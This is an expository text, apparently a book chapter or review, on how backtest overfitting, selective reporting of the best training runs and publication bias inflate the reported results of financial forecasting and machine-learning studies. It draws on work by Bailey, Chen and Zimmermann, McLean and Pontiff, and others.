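Even with a strong baseline and no leak, a worthless model can seem to beat the market if researchers try many versions of it and report the best one. Luck affects every version's results, and the top-ranked version usually benefited from it more than the others. Finance researchers use the term "backtest overfitting" for choosing a strategy because it fits chance patterns in the data used to test it.

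Machine learning gives researchers more room to report the best of many attempts than simple baselines do. The historical mean has no settings to adjust, so it produces only one result. A neural network has dozens of settings and gives a different result each time researchers train it, so they can make hundreds of attempts to beat the historical mean.

### The best of N worthless strategies

Over $y$ years of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$, or 0.45 for five years. The best of several such strategies will usually be well above zero. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the average Sharpe ratio of the best of $N$ independent strategies:

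$$E[\max_N]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[0.423\,a+0.577\,b\right].$$

Here $a$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $1/N$, so one strategy in $N$ would exceed it by luck. The value $b$ is higher, and only one strategy in about $2.718N$ would exceed it. The average best result, measured in standard deviations, lies between these two values.

For five strategies, the two values are 0.84 and 1.45. Their weighted average is 1.19, and dividing it by $\sqrt{5}$ for five years of data gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 0.53. For 70 strategies, the values are 2.19 and 2.56, and the expected best ratio is 1.07. The table extends the calculation, and its last column gives the length of data at which the expected best ratio would be exactly 1.

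| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Chance that at least one exceeds 1 over 5 years | Years at which the expected best is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 6% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 12% | 2.5 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 44% | 5.0 |
| 70 | 1.07 | 59% | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | nearly 100% | 10.6 |

The best of five worthless strategies looks about as good as the US stock market, and the best of 70 looks more than twice as good. The first few attempts matter most, since going from one to five adds 0.53 to the expected best ratio, while going from 70 to 1,000 adds only about 0.4. Hiding even a few failed attempts can therefore make a strategy look much better than it is.

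Bailey and colleagues also tried this on 1,000 artificial daily prices, about four years' worth, whose changes were random. They searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of the month to enter the market, how long to stay in, how large a loss to tolerate before getting out, and whether to buy or sell short. The best of 8,800 combinations bought on the 11th business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a test that did not account for the search gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero.

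If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would predict a best ratio of 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, about what 100 independent rules would produce. The estimate of 100 is only a rough guide, since it comes from a single simulated price series, but a number far below 8,800 makes sense because most of the rules overlap. For example, buying on the 11th and holding for four days gives nearly the same results as holding for five.

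In *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, Sun and Lyuu (2022) chose the rule that did best on the first 400 days of a random price series, where its Sharpe ratio was 1.62. Over the next 400 days, its ratio was about −1.02. They also suggest checking whether neighbouring settings give similar results, which a reader can do without new data. When they tested a rule based on two moving averages on random prices, a slight change in the length of an average could wipe out a good result, and the best pair of lengths produced only four trades. On artificial prices that a rule could exploit, neighbouring settings gave similar results.

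### Minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues turn the formula around to ask how much data a researcher needs for a given number of attempts. For a target Sharpe ratio $s$, and with $a$ and $b$ defined as before, the minimum backtest length in years is

$$\text{MinBTL}\approx\left(\frac{0.423\,a+0.577\,b}{s}\right)^2<\frac{2\ln N}{s^2}.$$

At this length, the best of $N$ worthless strategies has an average ratio of $s$. For a target of 1, the limit is 45 attempts with five years of data and only seven with two years. A researcher can reach 45 quickly. For example, one popular rule buys when a short moving average is above a long one, and ten candidate lengths for the averages make 45 pairs. For a ratio of 0.5, which is closer to what most strategies can achieve, the required length is four times as long, so 70 attempts would need 23 years of data.

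The minimum length gives less protection than its name suggests. Bailey and colleagues warn that a researcher with five years of data who goes beyond 45 attempts is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1. The table shows that the chance reaches 95% only at about 235 attempts, but it is already 44% at 45, so a researcher who stops at the limit will still be fooled nearly half the time. Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length a necessary condition, not a sufficient one.

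In these examples, the winner's expected ratio on new data is zero. Bailey and colleagues argue that it can be negative, because some series compensate for past gains. In one of their simulations, a strategy's accumulated profit tends to drift back towards a fixed level, so a rule that has done well tends to lose money afterwards. That could happen to a bet on the gap between two related prices, but it is a strong assumption for most strategies. Their other demonstration forces every strategy to have the same total profit over the two halves of the data. The winner of the first half must then do badly in the second by arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about markets.

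Setting aside the last few years as test data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Someone who tries 70 strategies can also try all 70 on the test data and report only the best one, and a reader can't tell whether this happened. Readers need to know the number of strategies tried, $N$, which Bailey and colleagues say authors almost never report.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

A researcher who has kept the returns of every strategy tried can measure how much the choice of the best one depended on luck. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2017), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, proposed repeating the selection many times on different halves of the data. The software library fynance implements the method, and its *pbo* documentation page describes the steps. The program cuts the test period into blocks, 16 by default, and lists every way of assigning half of them to a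 selection set and the other half to an evaluation set, which gives 12,870 splits for 16 blocks. For each split, it finds the strategy that did best in the selection set and ranks it against the others in the evaluation set. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy lands in the lower half of the ranking.

Suppose we have two strategies and four quarters of data. Strategy A gained 8% in the first quarter and lost 1% in each of the others, for a total of 5%. Strategy B gained 1% every quarter, for a total of 4%, so a reader who saw only the totals would choose A. There are six ways to split the quarters into a selection pair and an evaluation pair. In the three splits where the first quarter is used for selection, A is selected and then loses 2% in the evaluation set, while B gains 2%. In the other three, B is selected and gains 2% in the evaluation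 set, while A gains 7%. The selected strategy does worse in the evaluation set in all six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 100%.

If all the strategies are worthless and independent, the probability is around 50%, because performance in one half doesn't help predict performance in the other. It is near zero if one strategy is clearly and consistently better. The measure evaluates only the choice among the strategies. Ten equally profitable strategies would also score around 50%, and ten that share the same data leak could score close to zero, because the ones that exploit the leak best would win in every half. Calculating the probability also requires the returns of the failed attempts, so outsiders can't do it for a paper that reports only the best strategy.

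### The luckiest of thirty training runs

A researcher can make many attempts without ever changing the model, just by training it again. In the audit by Sitaula and Opitz, the best LSTM had an average RMSE of 54.06 points over 30 runs, against 53.16 for the persistence forecast, and the standard deviation across the runs was 0.56. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 30 will on average be about 2.04 standard deviations below the mean:

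$$54.06-2.04\times 0.56\approx 52.9.$$

There is about an 80% chance that at least one of the 30 runs beats persistence. An author who kept only the best run could report that the LSTM won.

A lead of only 0.26 points amounts to an out-of-sample R² of about 1% relative to persistence. On daily data, Campbell and Thompson's formula implies that a forecast this good would raise an investor's average excess return more than tenfold.

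Sitaula and Opitz don't report a minimum for this LSTM, but they report two for the simpler RNNs. The three-layer RNN averaged 53.97 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.37. The normal calculation predicts a best run of 53.40, and the actual best was slightly lower, at 53.24. The other minimum is 52.99, the best run of any one-layer RNN. The calculation fails for the least stable of the one-layer designs, where it predicts a best run of about 44, far below any actual run. A few very bad runs must have raised both the average and the standard deviation without improving the good runs. The LSTM's runs were much more consistent, so 52.9 is a reasonable estimate of its minimum, but the true value would be a little higher if its errors are also skewed towards bad runs.

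Reporting the best run also favors unstable models. The three-layer RNN had a better average than the LSTM, but its standard deviation over all 30 runs was only 0.31, so its expected best run is about 53.3. A paper that compared best runs would probably rank the LSTM first.

Sitaula and Opitz still did some selection, because they picked the design of each type with the lowest average error on the test data. This favoured the networks, so the finding that they did worse than the persistence forecast is more convincing.

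### How attempts multiply

Researchers make choices at many points in a typical study, and the numbers of options multiply. Suppose a team considers four network designs, three learning rates, five random seeds, two starting dates for the test, two rules for excluding small companies and three measures of success. Each option is defensible, and the combinations give $4\times3\times5\times2\times2\times3=720$ possible results. Simple rules can offer as much choice. Bailey and colleagues point out that a rule with seven independent yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and that over one year the best of 128 worthless versions has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6.

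Some of these choices do no harm. A team that picks the learning rate on validation data and then runs the test once has made only one attempt on the test data. Choices of seeds, dates, filters and measures are more likely to bias the reported result because researchers often settle them after seeing the test results. A researcher who gets a poor result may find a good reason to exclude the smallest companies, but would not have looked for one if the first result had been good.

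Attempts that resemble each other count as fewer. If two strategies always hold the same shares, trying both is the same as trying one. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, measures the effective number of attempts as

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of strategies and $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of strategies $i$ and $j$. If all are independent, only the $K$ correlations of each strategy with itself remain in the sum, and the effective number is $K$. If all are identical, every correlation is 1 and the effective number is 1. Five hundred strategies with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair count as 2.8.

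That last figure is too low. When Nikolopoulos simulated this case with worthless strategies, the best one was about as extreme as the best of 50 independent attempts. Luck in the part that all the strategies share affects them equally, but each strategy also has a part of its own, which gives 500 separate chances for a lucky result. The formula worked well when the strategies fell into many separate groups of near-copies. For example, 500 strategies in ten such groups behaved like ten independent attempts.

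### Selection on white noise

Nikolopoulos ran these simulations to measure how often selection alone produces an apparently significant result. The returns were white noise, meaning they were independent and random with an average of zero, so no strategy could have any skill. Each simulation covered ten years of daily returns. Nikolopoulos picked the strategy with the largest absolute Z and then checked it on later data. Z is the average return divided by its standard error, and its sign was ignored because a trader can reverse a strategy that reliably loses. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulations.

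| Strategies tried | Size of the winner's Z | Winners that pass the 5% significance test | Size of the winner's Z on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 22% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 2.52 | 92% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100% | 0.80 |

The simulated figures closely match the theory. Five strategies that a trader may also reverse are equivalent to ten attempts. For ten attempts, Bailey's formula gives a winning Z of 1.57, and the simulation gave 1.58. On later data the winner's Z was always about 0.8, the average size for a single worthless strategy. Testing the winner on fresh data therefore exposes the luck completely, provided the researcher looks at those data only once.

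Nikolopoulos then tuned two kinds of model on the same noise, trying 400 settings of boosted trees and 400 of a linear model, the elastic net. The settings were highly redundant, with an effective number of 2.9 for boosted trees and 1.7 for the elastic net. Even so, the best setting falsely looked significant in 88% of the simulations for boosted trees and 36% for the elastic net. On later data both rates fell back to about 5%. A paper that tunes a network and a regression equally may therefore still not compare them fairly.

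One cause is that many strategies trade only when a forecast is strong enough. Two models whose forecasts agree closely on ordinary days may disagree about which few days are extreme, so their trades can differ more than their forecasts do. With 1,000 forecasts that had a correlation of 0.9 with one another, adding a strict threshold raised the effective number of attempts from 1.2 to 3.3. The winner's average Z rose from 1.82 to 2.63 through luck, since the threshold added no skill.

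### Adjusting a strategy until it passes

Even without a large search, a researcher may adjust one good idea until its disappointing backtest becomes acceptable. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud of the investment firm Capital Fund Management modelled this process in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019). In their model, a researcher has a strategy that really works, but their firm accepts only strategies whose backtested Sharpe ratio exceeds a threshold. If the backtest falls short, the researcher makes small changes that reverse the strategy's positions in a random fraction $f$ of the data, and stops when the backtested ratio clears the threshold. Each reversal fits noise, so the adjusted strategy's true Sharpe ratio falls to $(1-2f)$ times the original.

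Suppose the true ratio is 0.5, the threshold is 0.7 and the backtest covers 20 years. The measured ratio then has a standard deviation of 0.22, so the strategy passes without adjustment only about 19% of the time. The researcher adjusts it the other 81% of the time. With $f=0.05$, the average true ratio after this process is about 0.46, but every strategy that reaches the firm's investment committee has a measured ratio of at least 0.7.

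For true ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, Rej and colleagues find that the backtest overstates later performance by a factor of about two, which they say matches their experience. They admit that their assumption that no adjustment ever improves a strategy is pessimistic. Even so, they predict a smaller fall than Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, which reports a median fall of 73% from backtest to live trading for 215 strategies sold by investment banks.

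In the model, selection can also inflate a real result. Even when a network has some skill, a paper will overstate that skill if the researchers stopped adjusting the network once it beat the baseline.

### How many attempts researchers disclose

Few papers report how many attempts it took to get the published result. Buczynski, Cuzzolin and Sahakian (2021), in *A review of machine learning experiments in equity investment decision-making*, looked for this information in 27 peer-reviewed articles from two decades. Most forecast a whole share index, and virtually all claimed great accuracy. The reviewers counted only configurations run on the test data, not those tried during training.

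Fifteen articles reported trying more than one configuration. The average was 70.7 but the median was 5, because a few articles had tried very many. Another article had used several configurations without saying how many, and two were too vague to classify. Buczynski and colleagues assumed that the remaining nine had used a single configuration, although no author in the set stated this explicitly. At least 16 articles therefore tried several configurations.

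For models with no skill and five years of test data, the formula for the expected maximum gives a best Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 for an article with the median number of attempts and about 1.1 for one with the average number. The formula assumes independent attempts, but those within an article are usually variants of one model, so the real figures would be lower.

Buczynski and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the 15 articles have no practical value. Some of the articles report an average over their runs, which is good practice, and when an article prints all its configurations, readers can correct for the selection. The reviewers' criticism of the significance tests is better justified. The articles always apply these tests to results that had already been picked, and a test that assumes one attempt gives little information about the best of 70.

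Selection can't explain all the results in these articles. Nine of them reported how often their models predicted the direction of the market correctly. In about half, most figures were between 50% and 62%, while in the others they ranged from 70% to 86%. The success rate of coin-toss predictions over 250 trading days has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, so the best of 70 independent sets of predictions would average about 58%. Selection could account for much of the first group, but hardly for a rate of 80%. A leak or a smoothed test series is a more likely cause of such high rates, and for longer horizons part of the rate may reflect that share prices usually rise.

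### Backtests and later performance

Quantopian, a company that let the public write trading algorithms on its website, stored the backtests users ran as well as their final algorithms, and could observe how each algorithm did afterwards. Academic papers lack such records. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) used them to study 888 algorithms with at least six months of later data.

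An algorithm's Sharpe ratio in the backtest barely predicted its later performance, with an R² below 0.025. The R² would be low even without overfitting, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is mostly noise. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, predicting with those exact ratios would still give an R² of only about 0.2. The low R² is therefore consistent with overfitting but is weak evidence for it.

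A second, more telling finding is that the more backtests a user had run while developing an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest. Selection should produce this pattern, whereas changing markets should hurt all algorithms about equally. The pattern could also arise if users with poor ideas kept testing for longer, but a poor idea would need many attempts to produce a good backtest, so this explanation also involves selection.

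Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models to predict later performance from many features of the backtest, and reported an R² of 0.17 on algorithms held out of training. They compared this with linear predictions from one feature at a time, a weak baseline. A linear regression on several features would have better tested whether the flexible models were needed. Volatility and the largest past loss predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did, which makes sense because volatility persists.

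### Thousands of versions of one study

When researchers publish their code, others can run the attempts that the original researchers did not report. *The Devil in the Details* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2025) does this for a method of forecasting the US equity premium that Farmer and co-authors published in 2023. The method assumes that the market is unpredictable most of the time but predictable during short "pockets". It fits a regression that gives recent days more weight, and uses the regression's forecast when its recent forecasts have had smaller errors than the historical mean. Otherwise, it uses the mean.

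Cakici and co-authors had earlier found a coding error that let future information into the original study. Farmer and co-authors responded in 2024 with a revised method that pulls the forecasts towards zero. Cakici and co-authors then identified nine decisions in the revised method that were made with little or no justification. These include where to cap extreme forecasts (six options), how strongly to shrink them (three) and how many days a pocket must last (five). Combining the options for all nine decisions gave 19,440 versions of the method.

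The published version was far better than most of them. For forecasts that combine several predictors, its accuracy was in the top percentile. Most versions did not beat the historical mean at the 5% significance level. Cakici and colleagues also changed one decision at a time and recorded the alpha of a strategy that moved between shares and Treasury bills:

| Version | Annual alpha |
|---|---|
| As published in 2024 | 4.51% |
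| With a time trend when identifying pockets, as in the 2023 paper | 1.65% |
| Forecasts pulled towards the historical mean instead of zero | 1.05% |

Farmer and co-authors had used both alternatives in the 2023 paper, and one of them also in an early draft of the revision. They had described the time trend as unimportant to their results. After 1990, the typical alpha across the versions was close to zero.

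This doesn't show that Farmer and co-authors searched thousands of versions and kept the best. The 19,440 versions are also closely related, so ranking in the top percentile is less remarkable than it would be among that many independent versions. Some versions are less sensible than others, since one of the nine decisions includes an option that uses future data to set position sizes. But the published figure of 4.51% depends on several choices that could reasonably have been made differently, and its standard error doesn't account for this. Menkveld and co-authors coined the term "nonstandard errors" for such variation, after 164 research teams reached different answers from the same data.

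Forecasts for thousands of individual shares seem more robust. In *Design Choices, Machine Learning, and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2024), Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach trained more than a thousand machine-learning models, varying the algorithm, target, predictors and training method. The variation between designs was 59% larger than the ordinary standard error. The average return of the long-short portfolios ranged from 0.13% to 1.98% a month, so reporting only the best design would have given a return about fifteen times that of the worst. But every design had a positive average return, so selection probably didn't create the result, though it can greatly exaggerate it.

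## How publication selects positive results

Publication bias can act at four points after a study is finished: when the researchers decide whether to write up the result, when they decide whether to submit it, when reviewers and editors judge it, and when other researchers choose what to cite.

### From the result to the reference list

Many null results, meaning results with no statistically significant effect, never reach a journal editor. The best evidence comes from social-science experiments that the US National Science Foundation paid for. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits had a list of these experiments, including unpublished ones. Stanford GSB, Malhotra's business school, reports that the team used 221 of them and asked the researchers to assess their own outcomes. The findings were strong in 41% of the experiments, mixed in 37% and null in 22%. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*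 (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results, which would be about 32 of 49 experiments.

Nobody keeps such a list for financial forecasting. A team can download prices, train a model and abandon it without leaving any record.

Some researchers don't submit null results that they consider worth sharing. In *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, 69% of researchers in this position thought that journals were unlikely to accept their results. About half did not know which journal to try, and 35% worried that null results attract fewer citations.

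Their pessimism seems justified. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra tested how economists judge studies that differed only in whether they found an effect. The economists considered the null studies less publishable, less important and of lower quality. They also thought the estimates were less precise, although the precision was identical. Journal editors penalised null results about as much as PhD students did. The penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, and reviewers may well expect a large effect from a new neural network.

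Editors can reduce this bias. In February 2015, the editors of eight health economics journals reminded reviewers that a study can have merit whether or not it rejects its null hypothesis. *Publication Bias and Editorial Statement on Negative Findings* (Blanco-Perez and Brodeur, 2020) estimates that this reminder lowered the share of statistically significant tests in those journals. The estimate doesn't distinguish between reviewers becoming more tolerant of null results and authors becoming more willing to submit them.

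Published null results may still go unread. Morais and Morey (2020), in *Documentation of the File Drawer Problem at Finance Conferences*, argue that editors prefer significant results because of competition for citations, as such results get cited more. The study they rely on found this citation advantage "only in some disciplines", so it may not hold in finance.

### Counting the null results

Finance journals publish very few null results. Morais and Morey report that Morey and Yadav had earlier examined about 5,740 empirical papers published in 29 finance journals from 2010 to 2014. Only 121 (2.1%) had non-significant results, and the share was slightly smaller in lower-ranked journals than in top ones. Morais and Morey then examined 3,425 empirical papers from the 2014 to 2018 meetings of the Financial Management Association, the largest annual academic finance conference in the US,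 and found that 14 (0.41%) had non-significant results.

The conference accepted about 760 papers a year, roughly ten times as many as the *Journal of Finance* publishes. If journal reviewers did most of the filtering, null results should have been more common at the conference than in journals. They were rarer, which suggests that authors do much of the filtering themselves.

These counts don't show how many null results are missing, because the researchers used a lenient 10% significance level and a typical finance paper contains dozens of tests. Political science shows a similar pattern. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, examined about 100,000 articles in the field and found that fewer than 2% of those using statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts.

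Journals accept registered reports based on the study's design, before the results exist, so they cannot select them for positive results. In psychology, Scheel and co-authors found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44% of 71 registered reports, as Lee recounts. Some of the gap may arise because researchers use registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

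There seems to be no comparable count for machine-learning conferences. *Position* (2024), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the field publishes almost only positive results and should welcome negative ones, but it does not measure the share of published results that are positive.

The most careful count of positive and negative results in machine learning research comes from physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. In a random sample of abstracts, 232 mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative results.

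McGreivy and Hakim also searched for every article that compared the speed of a neural network with that of a standard method, and found 82. The network was faster in 76 and slower in four. But 60 of those 76 articles used a weak baseline, including nine of the ten most cited, so a high citation count did not indicate a fairer comparison. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the studies with a stronger baseline, the standard method beat the network in seven.

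Authors also leave unfavorable comparisons out of the papers they publish. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on a type of network known to be slower than standard methods. Only seven compared its speed with those methods, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers in which the network outperformed standard methods, 61 reported the comparison in the abstract.

Selection can also affect published accuracy figures. In many fields, studies with larger samples report lower accuracy for machine learning, even though more data should not make a properly trained model less accurate. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) attributes this pattern to overfitting and publication bias. Accuracy varies more among small studies, so the lucky ones are further above the true figure, and these are the ones that get published.

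### How many positive papers are right

Suppose researchers propose 1,000 new forecasting methods, of which 100 are truly better than the baseline. Their tests detect a better method half the time (a power of 50%) and wrongly favour a worthless one 5% of the time. The tests then produce 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only the positive results, 50 of the 95 papers, or 53%, are right. In general, the share is

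$$\frac{\pi w}{\pi w+(1-\pi)\alpha},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of proposed methods that are truly better, $w$ is the power and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate.

Now suppose that every team tries ten independent specifications and reports the best. A worthless method then has a $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, chance of passing at least once, which produces 361 false positives. Even if the tests detect all 100 good methods, only 100 of the 461 positive papers, or 22%, report a method that works.

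| Methods truly better | Power | Specifications tried | Positive papers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1 | 53% |
| 10% | 34% | 1 | 43% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 10 | 71% |

The 34% power in the second row is realistic for market forecasts. It is the chance that a forecast with a true monthly R² of 0.43%, a level that Campbell and Thompson showed to be valuable, passes a one-sided 5% test on 30 years of data.

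Publishing the 905 null results would not change the 53%, but it would let readers estimate it. They would see 95 successes in 1,000 attempts and know that 1,000 worthless methods would have produced about 50, so roughly half of the successes must be luck.

Selection also exaggerates the advantage of methods that do work. Suppose a method's true advantage is two standard errors and journals publish only estimates of at least two. Half of the studies are published, and their estimates average 2.8 standard errors, 40% above the true advantage.

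In 2005 John Ioannidis used similar arithmetic to argue that most claimed research findings are false. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, object that his conclusion holds only for certain values of the inputs, and that he gave little evidence for those values. They cite an empirical estimate that 14% of findings in top medical journals are false. In the table, raising the share of good methods from 10% to 50% raises the share of correct papers from 53% to 91%, so the argument is hard to settle without evidence about the inputs.

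### The shrinkage formula

Hundreds of papers report that a single predictor forecasts which shares will do better than others, so researchers have enough data to estimate the effect of selection on this kind of finding. A predictor's t-statistic is the average return of a long-short portfolio built on it, divided by the standard error of that average.

Chen and Zimmermann write the t-statistic of predictor $i$ as

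$$t_i=\theta_i+Z_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true average return in units of its standard error and $Z_i$ is luck, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They assume that across all the ideas that researchers try, $\theta_i$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$. The best estimate of the true value is then

$$E(\theta_i\mid t_i)=\left(1-\frac{1}{1+\sigma_\theta^2}\right)t_i.$$

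The fraction $1/(1+\sigma_\theta^2)$ is the shrinkage, the share of the reported effect to remove. The less true returns vary between ideas, the more a high t-statistic reflects luck and the larger the shrinkage. If journals look only at the t-statistic, the formula doesn't require knowing how strictly they select, because two predictors with the same t-statistic need the same correction whether or not a journal published them.

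Chen and Zimmermann estimate $\sigma_\theta$ from how many published t-statistics are far above the usual threshold of 2. They rebuilt 207 published predictors, of which 183 had t-statistics above 2. The table shows the share of those 183 that also passed higher thresholds, alongside the shares the model predicts for three values of $\sigma_\theta$.

| | Published predictors | $\sigma_\theta=0$ | $\sigma_\theta=1$ | $\sigma_\theta=3$ |
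|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 66% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Above 4 | 40% | 0.1% | 3% | 39% |
| Above 6 | 14% | 0% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Implied shrinkage | | 100% | 50% | 10% |

If every predictor were worthless, selection would produce many t-statistics just above 2 and almost none above 4. The published t-statistics instead fit a model in which true effects, measured in standard errors, have a standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$ of about 3, so a t-statistic of 3 shrinks only to 2.7. The same model implies that at most about 5% of published predictors have a true return of zero or less.

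Chen and Zimmermann compare this with more elaborate models. Their own earlier estimates of shrinkage range from 8% to 17%. The results of Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, who found that most published predictors replicate, imply about 13%, as do those of Harvey, Liu and Zhu. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that publication bias accounts for 10 to 15% of the returns in the original papers.

This estimate applies to portfolios built as in the original papers, almost all of which weight shares equally. Chen and Zimmermann also cite two studies that mined accounting data for signals without regard to theory, and the same formula gives a rough shrinkage figure for each. Yan and Zheng weighted shares equally, and 30% of their 18,113 signals had t-statistics beyond ±2, compared with the 5% expected from luck alone. This implies shrinkage of about 27%. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto focused on portfolios that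 weight larger companies more heavily, and only 10 to 20% of their signals passed that threshold, which implies shrinkage of 41 to 68%. Researchers' ideas may be better than mechanically generated ones, but the 10 to 15% estimate should not be applied to portfolios dominated by large companies.

### Why the replication studies disagree

In 2020, Hou, Xue and Zhang tested 452 predictors and reported that 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. They attributed this largely to giving little weight to very small companies, which make up about 61% of US stocks but only 3% of their total value.

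Chen and Zimmermann say that small companies explain only about a third of the failures. When Hou and co-authors gave small companies full weight, 43% of the predictors still failed. Chen and Zimmermann think the larger cause is that only about 26% of the 452 strategies had clearly produced a significant return in the original papers. Some of the original researchers had shown a relationship by other means, and some had found nothing significant. Hou and co-authors also changed some definitions. For example, they made eight predictors from two measures of financial distress, neither of which had produced a significant long-short return in the original papers.

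The two sides therefore mean different things by "replicate". Chen and Zimmermann repeated the original procedure on the original period, and their t-statistics matched the published ones on average. This shows that calculation errors were rare in the original papers, but it can't detect luck, because a lucky result will appear again in the same data. Hou and co-authors asked whether the predictors produce significant returns under a common procedure that limits the influence of tiny companies. Their answer is useful to an investor, but they included strategies that nobody had claimed to be significant, and an insignificant result for one of those isn't a failed replication. About 158 of their strategies passed the strict test, more than the roughly 118 that the original papers had clearly shown to be significant.

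Harvey, Liu and Zhu argued in 2016 that most findings in financial economics are probably false, and the disagreement over this claim is again partly about what "false" means. They recommended raising the t-statistic threshold from 2 to about 3, and many published predictors fall between the two. Chen and Zimmermann simulated the 2016 model and found that 81% of the predictors in this range were real. Predictors that fail the stricter test have weaker evidence behind them, but most of them can still be real.

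Forecasts of the whole market do much worse in replications than predictors of individual shares. Chen and Zimmermann looked at 21 variables that the original papers had found to forecast the market in real time. In the replications by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, only ten had an effect in the same direction. Six were significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. Because there is only one market return a month, these forecasts tend to have t-statistics close to 2, and luck can explain most of a result that size.

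### Luck and trading after publication

A test on later data can measure selection without a model, because luck in the original sample should not continue afterwards. In 2016, McLean and Pontiff compared the returns of 97 published predictors in the original sample, in the years between the end of that sample and publication, and in the years after publication.

*Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) explains how McLean and Pontiff's design separates two causes of the decline in returns. Between the end of the original sample and publication, returns were 26% lower than in the sample. Few investors could have read the paper by then, so McLean and Pontiff attributed this drop to statistical bias. After publication, returns were 58% lower than in the sample. They attributed the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned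 of the pattern and weakened it by trading on it. A predictor that earned 1% a month in the original sample would have earned 0.74% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.42% after publication.

The 26% is an upper bound on bias if some investors learned of the pattern before publication, for example from a working paper. Chen and Zimmermann put the estimate's standard error at about 10 points, so the bias could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

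They also argue from the timing of the decline that most of it is not due to bias. A predictor's return in one month is almost unrelated to its return a few months later, so returns that were high by luck should drop as soon as the sample ends. Actual returns instead fall gradually, by about 25% after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten. This is consistent with mispricing that the market corrects slowly.

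Some of the evidence they cite is harder to reconcile with this account. Returns are also about half as large in years before the original samples began, when nobody could have been trading on the published result. Chen and Zimmermann suggest returns were lower because markets then had fewer of the small, illiquid shares on which many predictors depend. But selecting lucky periods would also make returns lower before and after the period studied.

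### Peer review against data mining

Journals might still add value if reviewers and economic theory filter out patterns that arose by chance. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) tested this in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by comparing published predictors with signals from a mechanical search. They generated 29,315 signals from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, by dividing one item by another or dividing the change in one item by the earlier value of another. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the signals with a t-statistic above 2 in the period the original paper covered. They then compared how the published predictors and the selected signals performed after that period.

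The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns, and the mined signals kept 51%. For a predictor that had earned 1% a month, the advantage of peer review was 0.02 percentage points a month. Reviewers had accepted a risk-based explanation for 18% of the predictors, and these later did no better than mined signals.

The result counts against both peer review and the strongest claims about publication bias. If t-statistics above 2 were mostly due to luck, the mined signals would have lost nearly all of their returns. The accounting data evidently contain many real patterns.

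The mined signals also complicate McLean and Pontiff's explanation of the decline after publication, because they weakened about as much as the published ones even though nobody had published them as such. Readers trading on papers may therefore be a smaller cause than general changes in the market, such as cheaper trading. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many mined signals resemble published ones, so trading on the published ones would weaken them too.

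### Published predictors as inputs to machine learning

The shrinkage estimates, McLean and Pontiff's 26% and the comparison with data mining all concern single predictors, not machine-learning models. But many models that forecast individual shares use published predictors as inputs, so the same selection affects them. Gu and colleagues, for example, took their 94 company characteristics from the literature.

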